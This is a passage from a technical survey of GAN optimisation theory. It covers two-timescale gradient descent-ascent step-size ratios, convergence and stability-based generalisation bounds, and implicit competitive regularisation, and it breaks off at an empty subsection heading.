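Heusel and colleagues also introduced the measure that they used to compare the trained generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained image classifier turns each image into a vector of features. With m and C for the mean and covariance of these features over generated images, and m′ and C′ for the same quantities over real ones, the squared distance is

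‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½).

A lower score is better. The score compares 50,000 generated images with the training images, so a low score shows a good match to the training set rather than to unseen data.

DCGAN and WGAN-GP, the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, were trained eight times for each setting with the Adam optimiser. The table gives the best scores after tuning the step sizes and the stopping time.

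| Model and data | τ in the two-rate runs | FID, two rates | FID, one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA (faces) | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1/5 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN (house numbers) | 1/10 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN (bedrooms) | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Using separate step sizes for the generator and discriminator gave the better score every time, although the identical scores for CelebA and SVHN may be a copying error in the paper. On CelebA and LSUN, every DCGAN run with a single shared step size eventually diverged. In all four DCGAN comparisons, however, the generator's step size was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's. Those runs support tuning the two step sizes separately, but they are poor evidence for giving the discriminator the larger one.

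Heusel and colleagues reply that step size alone doesn't determine how strongly one network disturbs the other, because the architecture, the loss and the size of the gradients matter too. The point about architecture is fair, because equal changes in weights can affect the two networks' outputs by very different amounts. The point about gradient size is weaker, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude. Heusel and colleagues also found no benefit from separate rates in BEGAN, a GAN whose training procedure already holds the two networks' losses in a fixed proportion.

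The WGAN-GP runs test this more directly, and they show that most of the critic steps in the inner loop were unnecessary, at least for this critic. The one-rate version took five critic steps per generator step, while the two-rate version took one that was three times as large. The single-step version reached a better score in slightly less time on both data sets (1,900 minutes against 2,010 on LSUN). On a text benchmark where the original code took ten critic steps, one larger step again did slightly better, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.35 against 0.38 for sequences of four characters.

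Their toy experiment shows the benefit of matching step sizes to curvature, not of making one player faster. The objective is (1 + x²)(100 − y²), which x minimises and y maximises, with a saddle point at zero. Equal step sizes of 0.01 failed, while 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y led straight to the saddle. Near that point the curvature is 200 in x and 2 in y, so with the unequal step sizes both players move at the same speed, shrinking by 2% per step.

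### A rate for strongly concave discriminators

Lin and colleagues supplied the missing rate in 2020, and their 2025 version simplifies the proof and gives explicit constants. For a smooth objective that is strongly concave in θ, with θ confined to a set of diameter R, they fix the step sizes at

η = 1/(16(κ + 1)²ℓ) for the generator and τη = 1/ℓ for the discriminator.

The ratio τ is therefore 16(κ + 1)², or 1,936 when κ = 10. With these step sizes, GDA visits an ε-stationary generator within order (κ²ℓΔ + κℓ²R²)/ε² gradient evaluations, where Δ is again Φ(w₀) − min Φ. This bound has the same κ²/ε² dependence as the bound for GDmax, but without the logarithmic factor.

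In the theorem, the discriminator's step size of 1/ℓ is no larger than that of the ascent steps inside GDmax. The high ratio of discriminator to generator step size comes entirely from shrinking the generator's step, which at κ = 10 is about 24 times smaller than in GDmax.

#### How the proof works

Let δₜ be the squared distance between the discriminator θₜ and the best response θ*(wₜ). The proof follows this tracking error through one iteration. The ascent step multiplies the squared distance to the old best response by at most 1 − 1/κ. Meanwhile the generator moves, and because the best response is κ-Lipschitz in w, it moves at most κ times as far. Combining the two effects gives

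δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ))δₜ + 2κ³‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖².

The generator's step has length η‖∇_w f(wₜ, θₜ)‖, and this gradient differs from ∇Φ(wₜ) by at most ℓ√δₜ. Substituting this, and using the small value of η, Lin and colleagues obtain

δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(4κ))δₜ + 4κ³η²‖∇Φ(wₜ)‖².

Old errors therefore die away geometrically, and new ones are proportional to the squared gradient of Φ. The error affects the generator through the descent inequality

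Φ(wₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ(wₜ) − (7η/16)‖∇Φ(wₜ)‖² + (9η/16)ℓ²δₜ.

A single step can still raise Φ if the discriminator is badly behind, so the proof adds up the whole run. Each squared gradient feeds into every later tracking error, but the geometric decay limits its total contribution to 4κ times its first one. With the chosen η, all these contributions together cancel at most 9η/256 of the 7η/16 that the same gradient gains, or about 8%. The only other cost comes from the discriminator's initial error, which is at most R² and also decays. Rearranging the sum gives

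average of ‖∇Φ(wₜ)‖² ≤ (40(κ + 1)²ℓΔ + 6κℓ²R²)/T,

with the constants rounded up. The average falls below ε² once T is of order κ²/ε².

The proof also explains the κ² in the ratio. Each generator step moves the best response up to κ times as far, and the discriminator needs about κ steps to catch up. The discriminator therefore lags its best response by roughly κ² times the length of a generator step, which produces a gradient error of about κ²ℓη‖∇Φ‖. This error is small relative to ‖∇Φ‖ only if η is well below 1/(κ²ℓ).

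In the penalised Dirac-GAN, f = wθ − (μ/2)θ² with μ = 0.1, the discriminator follows its best response closely. The theorem sets τ at about 2,120 and the generator's step size at about 0.00045. If training starts at w = 0.05 and θ = 0, the discriminator catches up with its best response, 10w, within a few dozen iterations and then stays about 5% above it as both fall. From then on, the generator's distance from the solution falls tenfold about every 490 iterations.

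#### Noisy gradients

When each gradient is an average over M samples, the bound gains a term of about 24κσ²/M, where σ² is the variance of a one-sample gradient. More iterations don't reduce this term, so Lin and colleagues set M at 48κσ²/ε², which brings the total number of samples to order κ³/ε⁴. For κ = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, M is 48,000 samples per step, whereas they used 100 in their GAN experiment. Their technique also works with one sample per step, but the total then rises to order κ³/ε⁵.

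#### Discriminators that satisfy the PL condition

Tracking doesn't require strong concavity. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Doan, 2021) assumes only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, in continuous time, where differential equations replace the steps. The proof follows the sum of Φ(w) − min Φ and a tenth of the gap Φ(w) − f(w, θ). If both players satisfy the PL condition, this sum shrinks exponentially when the ratio τ is 10(L′/μ)², where L′ measures how fast each player's gradient changes with the other's parameters.

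A GAN's generator would not normally satisfy the PL condition. Doan has a separate theorem for games in which only the maximising player satisfies it, but its bound depends on how far f starts above its lowest value over both players. That bound is infinite, because under the PL condition following f's gradient downhill in θ lowers f without limit. However, the proof of the two-sided theorem uses the generator's PL condition only in its final step. The inequality just before that step holds without the condition, and it bounds the average of ‖∇Φ‖² by order 1/T whenever Φ is bounded below.

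### Discriminators that are only concave

The tracking argument fails when f is concave in θ without curvature. Because the best response can jump, as in the bounded Dirac-GAN, its distance from θₜ can be large however slowly the generator moves. Lin and colleagues therefore track the gap in value,

gₜ = Φ(wₜ) − f(wₜ, θₜ).

If f is L-Lipschitz in w, so is Φ, and one generator step changes each by at most ηL². A small generator step can make the best response jump, but it can only slightly widen the gap between the current discriminator's value and the best available value.

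Keeping the gap small on average takes a second idea. For a concave objective, an ascent step of size 1/ℓ satisfies, for every fixed discriminator θ′,

f(wₜ, θ′) − f(wₜ, θₜ₊₁) ≤ (ℓ/2)(‖θₜ − θ′‖² − ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ′‖²).

Summing this over many iterations cancels the distances on the right in pairs and leaves at most ℓR²/2 in total. The cancellation works only if θ′ stays fixed, but the best response keeps changing.

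The proof gets round this by dividing the run into blocks of B iterations. Within a block, θ′ is the best response to the generator with which the block began. It goes out of date, but after j generator steps it is at most 2jηL² worse than the current best response. The average gap over a block is then roughly

ηL²B + ℓR²/(2B).

Longer blocks spread the fixed term ℓR²/2 over more iterations but leave θ′ further out of date. A block length of about (R/2L)√(ℓ/η) balances these two effects and gives an average gap of order LR√(ℓη).

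This error limits the generator's step size. It contributes a term of 16ℓLR√(ℓη) to the bound on the average squared gradient of the Moreau envelope, and that term doesn't shrink as T grows. To reduce it to ε²/4, Lin and colleagues set η to at most ε⁴/(4096ℓ³L²R²). Another term in the bound, 4Δ/(ηT), then requires T to be of order 1/ε⁶. With noisy gradients, both step sizes must be even smaller and the number of steps rises to order 1/ε⁸, although one sample per step is enough. GDmax has the same exponents in both cases.

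The step-size ratio is of order 1/ε⁴. A remark in the 2025 text mistakenly gives it as ε⁴, but the 2020 version is correct, and the step sizes in both versions agree with 1/ε⁴. For the bounded Dirac-GAN with ε = 0.1, the theorem's step sizes give a ratio of about 164 million. The generator would then need more than 30 million iterations to get from w = 0.25 to 0.05, where it becomes ε-stationary. The calculation in the opening section shows that a ratio somewhat above 400 is enough to keep the generator ε-stationary on this problem. The theorem has to cover every concave problem of this kind, so its step sizes are a poor guide to what any particular problem needs.

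### What converges

As with GDmax, these theorems guarantee only that some generator produced during training is nearly stationary. The algorithm that Lin and colleagues analyse returns a generator drawn at random from all the iterations, but they note that in practice people stop when the learning curve flattens.

The discriminator may also keep moving, as it does in the bounded Dirac-GAN, so the theorem is consistent with the well-known failure of GDA to converge on such problems. Usually only the generator matters in a GAN, but if someone needs both players near an equilibrium of a convex-concave game, Lin and colleagues suggest running the algorithm twice, once with a fast maximiser and once with a fast minimiser, and keeping the slow player from each run.

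Under the 2017 theorem, by contrast, both networks converge, including their last iterates, even if the discriminator's objective is nonconcave. But the theorem applies only near a suitable end point and does not bound how long convergence takes. Neither theorem gives a finite running time for a neural-network discriminator from an arbitrary starting point.

### Objectives with kinks

Many GANs use ReLU networks, which make their objectives nonsmooth. In their 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues extend the analysis to some nonsmooth problems, requiring only that f is Lipschitz, weakly convex in w and concave or strongly concave in θ.

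A fixed discriminator step size no longer works well in the strongly concave case. When the maximum is at a kink, the gradient doesn't shrink as θ approaches it, so fixed-size steps jump back and forth across the kink. Shrinking the steps usually fixes this, but if they kept shrinking, the discriminator would eventually fail to follow the generator. Lin and colleagues therefore use step sizes 1/μ, 1/(2μ), 1/(3μ) and so on within a block of about 1/√(μη) iterations, then start again from 1/μ. The table gives their results for all four settings, without constants or logarithms.

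| Objective | Step-size ratio τ | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, strongly concave | κ² | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
| Smooth, concave | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |
| Nonsmooth, strongly concave | varies within each block | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Nonsmooth, concave | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁸ |

Nonsmoothness in f increases the number of gradient evaluations needed mainly when it occurs in the discriminator's parameters. According to Lin and colleagues, Boţ and Böhm showed in 2023 that if f is nonsmooth only in w, the number of gradient evaluations for alternating two-timescale updates is of no higher order than in the smooth case.

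The extension doesn't cover all ReLU networks in GANs, although Lin and colleagues give these networks as a reason for it. Weak convexity allows downward kinks, as in |w|, but not upward ones, as in −|w|, because adding a parabola can't make an upward kink convex. Suppose the generator outputs max(0, wz) for standard normal noise z, and the critic is θx. The generator's average output is |w|/√(2π), so the Wasserstein objective contains the term −θ|w|/√(2π). For positive θ, this term has an upward kink at w = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

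### The experiments of Lin, Jin and Jordan

In the 2020 experiment, Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers, rather than a GAN, to withstand altered inputs. The classifier is the minimising player. The maximising player changes each training image to raise the classifier's loss and incurs a penalty proportional to the squared size of the change. A large enough penalty makes the maximising player's problem strongly concave. The nested method took 20 ascent steps per classifier step, with both step sizes at 0.001. Two-timescale GDA took one ascent step per classifier step, with the ascent step size still at 0.001 and the classifier's reduced to 0.00005.

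Both methods thus have 20 units of ascent for every unit of descent, but an iteration of the single-step method needs 2 gradients instead of 21. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two penalty strengths each, the single-step method reached higher test accuracy in the same time, with the largest advantage on CIFAR-10. This supports the idea that one can spread the ascent steps over many small classifier steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inner loop, because the classifier's step size also changed by a factor of 20, and a different step size might have helped the nested method.

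The 2025 paper compares the methods on robust logistic regression. The maximising player puts more weight on the samples that the classifier gets wrong, with a quadratic penalty for departing from equal weights. A nonconvex penalty on the classifier's coefficients makes the problem nonconvex. Lin and colleagues tried step-size ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000. On all six data sets, two-timescale GDA lowered the gradient norm of Φ faster per pass through the data than GDmax did. This is the most direct test of the theory because it measures the quantity the theorem bounds, but the inner problem is much easier than training a discriminator.

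Lin and colleagues' GAN experiments are very small. The real data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the discriminator is θ₁x + θ₂x² with a penalty of 0.001‖θ‖². The squared term lets the discriminator detect a wrong variance. With a generator of the form w₁ + w₂z, two-timescale updates reduced the gradient of f faster than Adam and RMSprop, another optimiser that rescales gradients. When a ReLU network with five hidden neurons replaced this generator, both adaptive optimisers did better than the two-timescale updates. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the problem's more complex structure, and suggest adding regularisation and adaptive step sizes to the two-timescale method.

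Neither GAN experiment includes GDmax, so they don't bear on the choice between one discriminator step and many. They do use a much smaller step-size ratio τ than the theorem would set. The penalty gives μ = 0.002 and ℓ is at least 1, so κ is at least 500 and the theorem would set τ above 4 million. The largest ratio in the experiments was 1,000.

### Faster methods with a single loop

Lin and colleagues don't claim that two-timescale GDA is optimal. They cite a proof that, for smooth, strongly concave problems, every gradient-based method needs at least order √κ/ε² evaluations in the worst case. Several nested-loop methods match that bound up to logarithmic factors. Two-timescale GDA needs order κ²/ε², which is worse by a factor of κ^1.5, or a million when κ = 10,000.

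Smoothed GDA, which Zhang and others introduced in 2020, recovers part of this loss without an inner loop. It keeps a third set of parameters, v, that slowly follows the generator, and adds a penalty (p/2)‖w − v‖² to the generator's objective. Each iteration takes one step on w, one on θ, and then moves v a little towards w. The nested proximal method of Thekumparampil and colleagues adds a similar penalty but solves each penalised game accurately before moving on.

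In 2022, Yang and others extended smoothed GDA to discriminators that satisfy the PL condition. Lin and colleagues report the resulting bound as order κ/ε², which is a factor of κ better than the bound for plain two-timescale GDA and requires a weaker assumption. Yang and others also closed the gap between the bounds for large batches and single samples, which was still open for plain two-timescale GDA in January 2025.

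Xu and others (2023) studied alternating updates, which are closer to most GAN code than the simultaneous updates in Lin and colleagues' theorems. Their method takes one projected step per player and converges in both nonconvex-concave and convex-nonconcave problems. Lin and colleagues say it has the lowest gradient count of any single-loop method for finding a pair (w, θ) at which both players' gradients are small. But in the concave case, turning such a pair into an ε-stationary generator doubles the exponent of 1/ε, and nested proximal methods still have the best known bound for finding such a generator.

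## The case that simultaneous updates make the generator generalise better

The cases for GDmax and for two-timescale GDA both rest on how quickly a method lowers Φ, which in practice one can compute only on the training set. A generator may do well there and still match the true distribution badly. Farnia and Ozdaglar argue that the update rule affects the gap between training and true performance, and that GDA with similar step sizes for both networks should keep this gap smaller than GDmax does. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2020), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, also favour training the two networks together, but argue instead that an optimal discriminator is of little use to the generator, and that good images must therefore come from the interaction of two partly trained networks.

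### Two training runs that differ in one sample

Farnia and Ozdaglar measure generalisation error as the expected value of r(w) − r_S(w), where r(w) is the trained generator's primal risk on the true distribution and r_S(w) is its primal risk on the training set. They bound this error using algorithmic stability, a method that Bousquet and Elisseeff developed in 2002 and Hardt, Recht and Singer applied to stochastic gradient descent in 2016.

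The argument is simplest for an ordinary loss with no discriminator. Suppose one model is trained on n samples, and a second is trained on the same samples except that one of them, z, is replaced with a fresh sample. The first model was trained on z, so on average its loss on z equals the training loss. The second was not, so on average its loss on z equals the population loss. If replacing one sample never changes the loss on any sample by more than ε, the training and population losses differ by at most ε on average.

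To find ε for GDA, start both runs from the same parameters and let them draw samples in the same order, one per iteration. Let δₜ be the distance between the two runs' parameters (w, θ) after t iterations. When both runs draw the same sample, the smoothness of f limits how far the step can push them apart:

δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηℓ max(1, τ)) δₜ.

The number multiplying δₜ is the expansion factor, and it depends on the larger of the two step sizes. With probability 1/n the runs draw the replaced sample instead. Their gradients then differ even at identical parameters, which for τ = 1 adds at most 2ηL to the distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The expected distance therefore satisfies

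E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηℓ) E δₜ + 2ηL/n,

and adding up T iterations from δ₀ = 0 gives

E δ_T ≤ (2L/(nℓ)) [(1 + ηℓ)^T − 1].

This bound shrinks as 1/n with more data, but its exponential growth with the number of iterations soon outweighs that. With ηℓ = 0.01, the term in square brackets is 1.7 after 100 iterations and about 21,000 after 1,000.

Shrinking step sizes slow the growth. If both step sizes are c/t, the expansion factors between iterations t₀ and T multiply to at most (T/t₀)^(cℓ). The two runs also stay identical until they first draw the replaced sample, which happens within t₀ iterations with probability at most t₀/n. For an objective between 0 and 1, Farnia and Ozdaglar combine these facts into the bound

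t₀/n + (2LL_w/(nℓ)) (T/t₀)^(cℓ),

where L_w is the Lipschitz constant of f in w alone. Balancing the two terms gives an error of order T^(cℓ/(cℓ+1))/n. With cℓ = 1 this is √T/n, so a hundred times as many iterations raise the bound tenfold. The schedule is very cautious, however. All its step sizes between iteration 1,000 and iteration 1,000,000 add up to less than 7c, whereas GANs often train with a constant learning rate.

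### Objectives that are convex in the generator

The expansion factor is smaller when f is convex in w and concave in θ. If f is also μ-strongly convex and μ-strongly concave, one equal-step GDA iteration multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ημ + η²ℓ²/2, which is below 1 for small η. The runs then pull together at every step, and their distance levels off where this pull balances the new difference of 2ηL/n. Farnia and Ozdaglar obtain the following bounds, which hold however long training lasts:

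- GDA: 2LL_w / ((μ − ηℓ²/2)n)
- GDmax: 2L_w² / (μn)

Both bounds are of order 1/n. Since L ≥ L_w, the GDmax bound is never the larger one, so this case gives no reason to prefer simultaneous updates.

Without strong convexity and concavity, GDA can do much worse. The expansion factor is then √(1 + η²ℓ²), and the bound grows in proportion to (1 + η²ℓ²)^(T/2). Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this exponential growth actually occurs for the bilinear objective f(w, θ; z) = w·(z − θ). GDA spirals outwards on this objective, as it does in the Dirac-GAN without a limit on θ, and so does the difference between two runs.

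The proximal point method avoids this. Each of its steps moves to the saddle point of

f(w′, θ′) + ‖w′ − w‖²/(2η) − ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2η),

so it in effect uses the gradients at the new point instead of the old one. In convex-concave problems such a step never increases the distance between two runs. Only the replaced sample adds to it, and the error is at most 2ηLL_wT/n, which grows linearly with T. If one stops after a number of iterations proportional to √n and averages the generators, the population primal risk exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most √(2D²LL_w/n), where D bounds the initial distance from the solution.

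Farnia and Ozdaglar checked these results on 1,000 samples from a 50-dimensional normal distribution, with a step size of 0.02 and the norm of each player's parameters limited to 100. On the bilinear objective, the generalisation error of stochastic GDA grew exponentially for about 15,000 iterations, until the parameters reached the limit, and then oscillated with an amplitude of 6.2. The growth rate in the theorem corresponds to a factor of about 20 over that period. The error of the proximal point method stayed below 0.5 for all 20,000 iterations. The error of full-batch GDmax also grew on this objective, but the error of stochastic GDmax did not. When they added quadratic terms with μ = 0.1, the errors of both GDA and the proximal point method remained bounded.

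The generalisation error in the bilinear problem is w·(E[z] − z̄), where z̄ is the training average. GDA generalises badly here because it fails to converge, which makes w grow. Updating both players at once is therefore not enough to ensure good generalisation.

### Nonconvex generators and the condition on τ

The theorem that favours GDA keeps strong concavity in θ but allows f to be nonconvex in w, as it is for a neural-network generator. The generator's step size is c/t and the discriminator's is τc/t, with τ between 1 and κ². Leaving out constants, Farnia and Ozdaglar obtain

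- GDA: T^(a/(a+1))/n, with a = (√τ + 1)cℓ
- GDmax: T^(b/(b+1))/n, with b = (κ/2 + 1)cℓ

The bound grows more slowly with T when its exponent, a or b, is smaller, so GDA has the better bound over long runs when τ < κ²/4. For example, with κ = 10, cℓ = 0.1, T = 100,000 and τ = 1, T raised to its exponent is about 7 for GDA and 75 for GDmax. The two values are equal at τ = 25.

The difference comes from how far the discriminator can move. If two runs have generators a distance δ apart, GDmax may immediately place their discriminators κδ apart, because the best response can move κ times as far as the generator. The generators then receive different gradients and separate further. Under GDA, one step adds at most τηℓδ to the distance between the discriminators. A difference between the generators affects the discriminators at a rate of τηℓ, and the resulting difference between the discriminators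 affects the generators at a rate of ηℓ. The geometric mean of these rates is ηℓ√τ, which explains the √τ in the bound.

The threshold of κ²/4 depends on a mistake in the 2020 proof. Farnia and Ozdaglar claim that the maximised objective Φ is ℓ(1 + κ/2)-smooth, but their calculation supports only the larger constant ℓ√(1 + κ²). The penalised Dirac-GAN with μ = 0.1 is a counterexample to their claim, because the smaller constant would limit the curvature of Φ to about 6.6, but the curvature near the solution is 10. Correcting the constant raises the threshold at κ = 10 from 25 to about 82, which is still far below the ratio of 1,936 that Lin and colleagues' convergence theorem sets for the same κ.

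That correction helps GDA, but the comparison has a more basic weakness that works against GDA. High curvature doesn't necessarily drive two runs apart. Where Φ curves upwards, gradient descent brings nearby generators closer together, as long as the steps are too short to overshoot. Only downward curvature separates them, and it is at most ℓ because Φ is ℓ-weakly convex. For step sizes η up to 2/((κ + 2)ℓ), a gradient step on Φ therefore has an expansion factor of at most 1 + ηℓ, which doesn't contain κ.

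The shrinking schedule c/t soon satisfies this condition. For large T, the GDmax exponent in Farnia and Ozdaglar's setting then falls to cℓ/(cℓ + 1), so with the numbers above the power of T is about 3 instead of 75. A separate theorem of theirs, which doesn't need concavity, gives GDA the same exponent when the step sizes are equal (τ = 1). GDA's apparent advantage therefore came from a loose bound for GDmax.

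A separate theorem covers any smooth objective with values between 0 and 1. It bounds GDA's error at order T^(cℓ/(cℓ+1))/n when neither step size exceeds c/t. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove no such bound for GDmax, because without strong concavity the best response may jump. They count the missing bound in favour of GDA, but it doesn't imply that GDmax has a large error. In the bounded Dirac-GAN, the best response jumps between −1 and 1, yet GDmax keeps the generator within one step length of the solution, so two runs on nearly identical data can't end far apart.

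### The swap of the maximum and the average

All these bounds rely on the step from stability to generalisation, and for GANs that step has a gap. In the 2020 version, Farnia and Ozdaglar begin their proof by writing the training primal risk as

(1/n) Σᵢ max over θ of f(w, θ; zᵢ).

This is an average of maxima, in which each sample has its own best discriminator, whereas the primal risk of a GAN is the maximum of an average, in which one discriminator has to score all the samples. The two usually differ. For example, a discriminator that was given only one real image could assign it the highest possible score without learning anything about the others.

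The swap is valid in some minimax problems. Ozdaglar and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, in which an adversary alters each training image to mislead a classifier. The adversary chooses each alteration separately, so maximising the average is the same as maximising each term. The problem then reduces to minimising an ordinary loss, and the original stability theorem holds.

A small example shows that the theorem can fail when the discriminator is shared. Let the data be 1 or −1 with equal probability and let

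f(w, θ; z) = (w − z)θ − ½θ², with θ between −0.05 and 0.05.

With n = 10,000 samples, training the generator to the minimum of the training primal risk gives w = z̄. Replacing one sample moves w by at most 0.0002, and since θ is at most 0.05, f changes by at most 0.00001. The theorem would therefore limit the generalisation error to 0.00001. At w = z̄, the training primal risk is 0 and the population primal risk is z̄²/2, which averages 0.00005. The average error is therefore five times the theorem's limit, even though f is strongly concave in θ.

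Strong concavity lets us repair the argument. Let θ*(w) be the best response to w on the true distribution. On the training set, the best discriminator does at least as well as θ*(w), so the generalisation error is at most the difference between the population and training averages of f(w, θ*(w); z). The function f(w, θ*(w); z) is an ordinary loss with no maximisation over the training set, so the argument about replacing one sample applies to it. As w changes, this loss changes both directly and through θ*(w), which moves up to κ times as far as w, so the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most L√(κ² + 1).

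Under strong concavity, if replacing one sample moves each player's parameters by at most ε on average, the generalisation error is at most L√(κ² + 1)ε. Ozdaglar and colleagues state the theorem in this form and credit it to the 2021 conference version of Farnia and Ozdaglar's paper. They keep the bound without κ only for problems that allow the swap. Farnia and Ozdaglar still conclude in the conference abstract that GDA should generalise better when both players have similar learning rates.

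The extra factor raises the bounds for both update rules but doesn't change which exponent is smaller. For GDmax, the calculation of how far the runs separate also needs revising, because it too gives each sample its own best discriminator. When the samples share a discriminator, replacing one sample can move the best response by up to 2L/(μn). Each full-batch GDmax step can then add up to 1 + κ times as much new difference between the runs as a step on an ordinary loss. So κ makes GDmax less stable in the worst case, but it multiplies the bound and need not enter the exponent of T.

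The repair fails when the objective isn't strongly concave in the discriminator, because κ is then infinite. Farnia and Ozdaglar's nonconvex-nonconcave theorem therefore loses its support when the discriminator is shared, the case closest to real GANs.

### Later stability results

Ozdaglar and colleagues extended the analysis to discriminators that are only concave. Their bound on the same generalisation error is

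2C√(Lℓε) + Lε,

where C limits how large the parameters of the best discriminator need to be. One can obtain a bound of this type by subtracting a small penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the objective. The penalty lowers the maximum by at most λC²/2 and makes the best response change with w at a rate of at most ℓ/λ. A smaller λ distorts the objective less but lets the discriminator move further, and balancing the two effects produces the square root. If ε is of order 1/n, the error is now of order 1/√n instead of 1/n.

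A similar bound holds for nonconcave discriminators if some training procedure can get within any tolerance γ of the best discriminator, and the discriminator it produces changes at a rate of at most order 1/γ as the generator changes. Ozdaglar and colleagues consider such an assumption plausible for heavily overparameterised networks, because gradient methods behave well on them. They also argue that even a good bound on this error can be misleading, and propose the primal gap as a better measure.

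Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, analysed stochastic GDA at about the same time as Farnia and Ozdaglar. They proved that it attains optimal generalisation bounds in convex-concave problems, whether or not the objective is smooth. These bounds require step sizes and a stopping time suited to n, so they are consistent with the exponential growth on the bilinear problem, which occurs at a fixed step size as T increases.

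Lei and colleagues also cover objectives that become convex in w and concave in θ after adding suitable quadratic terms. For nonconvex-strongly-concave problems, Ozdaglar and colleagues give a primal risk bound of L(1 + κ)ε, which is at most √2 times the repaired bound above, so two independent analyses give a factor of about κ.

Some of this work avoids the problem of swapping maximum and average by using a weaker measure, the weak primal-dual risk:

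max over θ of E[r(w_S, θ)] − min over w of E[r(w, θ_S)].

Here w_S and θ_S are the players trained on S, and the expectations are taken over training sets and the algorithm's random choices. The discriminator θ in the first term must therefore perform well against all the generators that different training sets would produce, whereas a real adversary could adapt to the one that training did produce. So a low weak risk is a less useful guarantee for a GAN than a low primal risk.

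Researchers still use the weak measure. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) applies it to methods whose gradient estimates are wrong on average as well as noisy, and uses stability to bound the generalisation part. *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) studies stochastic GDA on a network of machines whose successive samples are correlated because they come from a Markov chain. Its minimax bounds have the same structure as those for independent samples but assume a convex-concave objective, which excludes neural-network generators.

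### Implicit competitive regularisation

Schäfer and colleagues extend Arjovsky and Bottou's objection to perfect discriminators into a dilemma for every explanation of GANs based on Φ. An unrestricted discriminator can exploit flaws that no person would notice, so at its optimum the loss is the same for good and bad generators. Schäfer and colleagues don't compare training and test error.

One can prevent this by limiting how much the discriminator's score may differ between similar images, but that requires a measure of similarity. This is usually the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which poorly reflects how similar the images look to people. Schäfer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Chen and others, who trained a generator with a direct solver for the optimal transport problem. The generator came closer to the data in Wasserstein distance than WGAN-GP did, but its images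 looked worse. They also cite a large 2017 comparison by Lucic and others, which gave each GAN loss the same amount of tuning and found no systematic differences.

They conclude that good images must result from the training dynamics. They call the mechanism implicit competitive regularisation, meaning that training both networks together creates stable points that would not be stable if one network trained while the other stayed fixed. Their "simultaneous" training includes alternating updates, so they are contrasting training the networks together with training one of them to completion.

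#### A game with a stable point that neither theory predicts

The simplest example is

f(w, θ) = w² + 10wθ + θ², which w minimises and θ maximises.

For any fixed w, the maximising player can raise f without limit, so no best response exists and GDmax can't start. At w = 0, θ = 0 is that player's worst choice. GDA can still converge to (0, 0), depending on the step sizes. The table gives the three pairs of step sizes that Schäfer and colleagues tried, with the average change in scale per iteration calculated from the GDA formulas.

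| Step size for w | Step size for θ | τ | Change per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 1/9 | shrinks by 3.8% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | grows by 4.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 | grows by 11.6% |

The term 10wθ makes convergence possible. If θ moves away from zero to increase θ², w moves in the opposite direction and makes 10wθ strongly negative, so moving θ back toward zero then increases f. This works only if w responds quickly enough. For small steps, GDA converges in this game only when τ is below 1, so the discriminator must be slower. The two-timescale theorems require a faster discriminator, but they assume that f is concave in θ, or at least that discriminator training has a stable end point, and neither holds here.

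#### From slow discriminators to good images

Schäfer and colleagues connect such stable points with image quality by assuming that a discriminator learns to detect visually obvious flaws faster than subtle ones. A discriminator facing a good generator, whose flaws are subtle, then improves only slowly. In the example, the point is stable because the maximising player learns slowly, so training should tend to settle near good generators.

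They tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by stopping GAN training early at several points, which gave generators of different quality. Against each frozen generator they trained a new discriminator, starting from a network already trained to classify CIFAR-10's ten types of object. All the discriminators eventually reached almost perfect accuracy, but they improved more slowly against generators with a higher inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied the images are. This supports the assumption, although the inception score itself comes from a neural network, which may respond to the same image features as the discriminator.

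In a second experiment, Schäfer and colleagues looked for the stabilising effect in a GAN trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained it until it produced good images, then continued training either the discriminator alone or both networks, with the same learning rate and number of iterations. The discriminator's loss soon fell almost to zero when it trained alone, but stayed roughly stable when both networks trained. The discriminator also changed less when both trained, in its weights and in its outputs on 1,000 reference images.

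The overtrained discriminator was easy to exploit. After a few iterations of generator training against it, its loss rose rapidly, while the earlier discriminator's loss rose only slowly. This suggests that joint training keeps the discriminator away from solutions that work only against one fixed generator. However, the stability was temporary, and joint training would also have diverged eventually. The experiment also has no matching run from a poor generator, so it doesn't show that joint training stabilises good generators more than bad ones.

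In a smaller test, both players were networks with 28 weights, and the generator had to approximate the point (2, 2) without being able to reach it exactly. When the discriminator received both coordinates at the same scale, the generator alternated between matching one and matching the other. When Schäfer and colleagues shrank the second coordinate to a hundredth of its size, the generator spent long periods matching the first. It had learned which error affected the discriminator more, although the loss did not explicitly measure this.

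#### Strengthening the effect

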